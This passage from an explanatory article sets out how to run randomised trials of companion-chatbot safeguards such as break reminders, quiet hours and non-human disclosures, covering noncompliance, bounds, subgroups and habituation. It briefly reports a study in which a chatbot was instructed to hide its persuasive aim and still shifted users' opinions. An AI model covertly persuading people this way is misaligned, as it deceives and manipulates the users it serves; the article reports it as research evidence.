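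A university would survey participants before assignment and again after eight weeks, asking about loneliness, attachment to the chatbot and time with other people. The classifier would count how often users shared intimate information, and people would check a sample from each group. If Bores is right, attachment will be lower in the schedule group than in the control group. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, loneliness or intimate disclosure will be higher, especially among people who were isolated at the start. Comparing the "calm only" and "emotional only" groups would show whether timing matters.

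Laestadius told Kokal that such research is difficult because ethical approval is hard to get for studies of people in crisis and because the chatbot companies hold the data. She would like the companies to share it with researchers and commit to publishing whatever they find. A trial could exclude anyone whose recent conversations suggest a risk of suicide and let an independent board stop it early. These steps would protect participants, but the exclusion would leave out the people Laestadius worries about most. In addition, 12,500 people are too few to rule out a rare but serious harm. Even so, a clear rise in loneliness among milder cases would be a strong reason to change the reminders.

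The trial could also test the notice's wording. Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, writes that New York's notice also tells users that the companion can't feel human emotion, but the section that the New York State Senate publishes doesn't require that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that content can matter. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim of persuading them. The chatbot shifted this group's opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much as it shifted the other groups' opinions.

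### Several warnings in one trial

Each extra group raises the risk of a false positive. If a company tests four useless warnings against a control group, the chance that at least one looks significant is almost one in five. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the Holm correction, which limits this risk. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 4, the next smallest below 0.05 / 3, and so on until one misses its threshold.

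Kaji considers what happens when people don't get the treatment they were meant to get. He reprints data from an Ethiopian experiment that assigned communities to microfinance, family planning, both or neither. Of the survey observations from communities assigned to family planning alone, 38% came from places where agencies had introduced both programmes.

The same could happen in a chatbot's settings menu. Suppose a company invites one group to set quiet hours, invites another to schedule a nudge, and hides both tools from the control group. In the quiet-hours group, 4% set quiet hours and another 2% open the menu and choose the nudge instead. If each tool cuts its users' time by 30 minutes a day, the ITT is 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 minutes. Dividing by the 4% who set quiet hours gives 45 minutes, which is too high because the ITT includes the nudge's effect.

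Comparing the tools with each other is harder still. Kaji proves that with three or more groups and this kind of switching, the data can't show how much better one treatment is than another for any fixed group of people. Neither strong versions of monotonicity nor a larger sample solves this. The people who end up with quiet hours differ from those who end up with the nudge, so the data never give the average outcome of the same people under both. Two populations in which the tools have different effects can therefore produce identical data.

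Each tool can still be compared with no tool, as in an ordinary two-group trial, if everyone either takes the tool they were offered or gets nothing, and the control group gets nothing. A company can ensure this by showing each group only its own tool. But comparing the two CACEs can still mislead, because different people may accept each tool. Suppose quiet hours cut use by 30 minutes a day among people who accept them, and the nudge cuts it by 20 minutes among people who accept it. Quiet hours look better, but if the first group had been chatting for three hours a day and the second for one, the nudge achieved the larger proportional cut and might have done better in both groups.

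Pop-ups usually avoid this problem because the company controls who sees them. In AI Watchdog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues used the same classifier and prompt generator for both in-chat warnings, and nobody could switch from one warning to the other.

Where people can switch, Kaji proposes asking them which option they prefer before the random draw. The draw gives each person a somewhat higher chance of their stated favourite, which makes it in their interest to answer honestly. The analysis then assumes that everyone ends up with either the assigned option or the favourite. Among people with the same favourite:

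effect of favourite relative to alternative = (average outcome if assigned favourite − average outcome if assigned alternative) / share of those assigned the alternative who take it

Suppose users who prefer the nudge spend 60 minutes a day chatting when assigned to it and 57 when assigned to quiet hours. If 60% of those assigned to quiet hours use them and the rest go back to the nudge, the nudge leads to 3 / 0.6 = 5 more minutes of chatting a day than quiet hours among people who prefer the nudge but would accept quiet hours. The company can partly check the assumption that the rest go back to the nudge by looking for users who ended up with something else.

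Kaji acknowledges that the method is hard to enforce when people can get an equivalent treatment elsewhere, as they can with a phone timer. People's preferences may also change between the question and the trial. A company that only has to choose which invitation to send doesn't need any of this, because it can compare the invitations' ITTs.

### The people behind the estimate

The CACE describes compliers, who may not be the people most at risk. For an invitation, the evaluator can find out what compliers are like. Suppose 30% of the invited users who enrol in Trusted Contact were lonely before the trial, compared with 60% of the control users who enrol. If 6% of the invited group and 2% of the control group enrol, lonely people who enrolled make up 1.8% of the invited group and 1.2% of the control group. Dividing this 0.6-point difference by the 4-point difference in enrolment shows that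 only 15% of compliers were lonely. The invitation mostly recruited people who were not lonely, and we can learn little from its CACE about the lonely people who would have enrolled without it.

This matters most when a company or legislature plans to extend an intervention to people it didn't reach in the trial. Bounds show how much remains unknown. Suppose a reminder reaches 30% of users and makes them 5 percentage points more likely to log off by midnight, while 40% of the users it didn't reach log off by midnight. If it reached them too, it could in principle make all of that 40% log off after midnight, or make the other 60% log off by midnight. The average effect on all users is therefore between 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 40 = −26.5 points and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 60 = 43.5 points.

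Two assumptions narrow the range. If the reminder never makes anyone stay later, the lower limit rises to 1.5 points. If it also helps the other users no more than it helps compliers, on average, the upper limit falls to 5 points. The second assumption is often reasonable, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo dispute the first for non-human reminders, so an evaluator of those reminders shouldn't take it for granted.

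It is better to measure the effect on vulnerable users directly, using subgroups chosen before the trial. One candidate is people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that they have lower well-being. This may be due to selection, but it is still a good reason to check whether a warning affects them differently. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is an example of how to plan for this. It randomly assigned people to three weeks with Replika or a control activity, and its first hypothesis was that people who were lonelier at the start would come to see the chatbot as more human.

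As with covariates, the evaluator has to define subgroups by characteristics users had before assignment. The evaluator should also keep them few, because each extra subgroup raises the risk of a false positive. Detecting a difference in effect between two subgroups that each make up half of the sample takes four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### Effects that fade and products that change

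People get used to messages and stop noticing them, which psychologists call habituation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that habituation could weaken the effect of their disclosure, which each participant saw in only one conversation. People have little time to get used to a turnout reminder, because the election is usually days away, but a user may see the same break reminder a hundred times in a year.

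Comparing people's first reminder with their tenth doesn't measure habituation, since the people who reach a tenth are those whom the first nine didn't put off. The number of reminders has to be random. A company could leave one group without reminders for six months, remind another throughout, and stop reminding a third after two months. The results in the sixth month have different explanations:

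- If all three groups behave alike, the reminders have stopped working.
- If both reminded groups chat less than the control group by the same amount, the early reminders created a habit and the later ones add nothing.
- If only the group that still gets reminders chats less, the reminders work but have to continue.

Lin and colleagues count anyone who got part of a treatment as fully treated, unless the researchers randomised the dose or specified another analysis in advance. That rule fits this design. A user who saw one reminder and a user who saw forty normally both count as reminded, and the CACE is the average effect of whatever number of reminders people happened to see.

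The product also changes during a long trial. A new model affects both groups, so each month's comparison stays valid, but if the effect shrinks between January and June, users may have got used to the reminders or the model may now give similar advice in its replies. To separate these explanations, the company can start reminding another random group in June. If the first reminders work as well on this group as they did on the original group in January, the original group has got used to them. If the new group responds as weakly as the original group does in June, something else has changed.

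An old result may not apply to a new model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one persuasive prompt, on policies where they already knew chatbots could change minds, and they caution that other models and styles may give different results. Turnout researchers dealt with a similar problem by repeating their experiments over many elections. An AI company can repeat its trial every quarter, and the combined result for a year is more precise than any single trial's.

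Chance can also look like a trend when a trial is repeated. Suppose four quarterly trials of a reminder give effects of −1.5, −0.9, −0.2 and −0.4 points, each with a standard error of 0.6. The reminder seems to be wearing out, but if its true effect had stayed the same all year, the four results would still differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. The average effect is −0.75 points, with a standard error of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the size of the effect from 1.5 points to 0.4 between two quarters, each trial would need nearly five times as many users.
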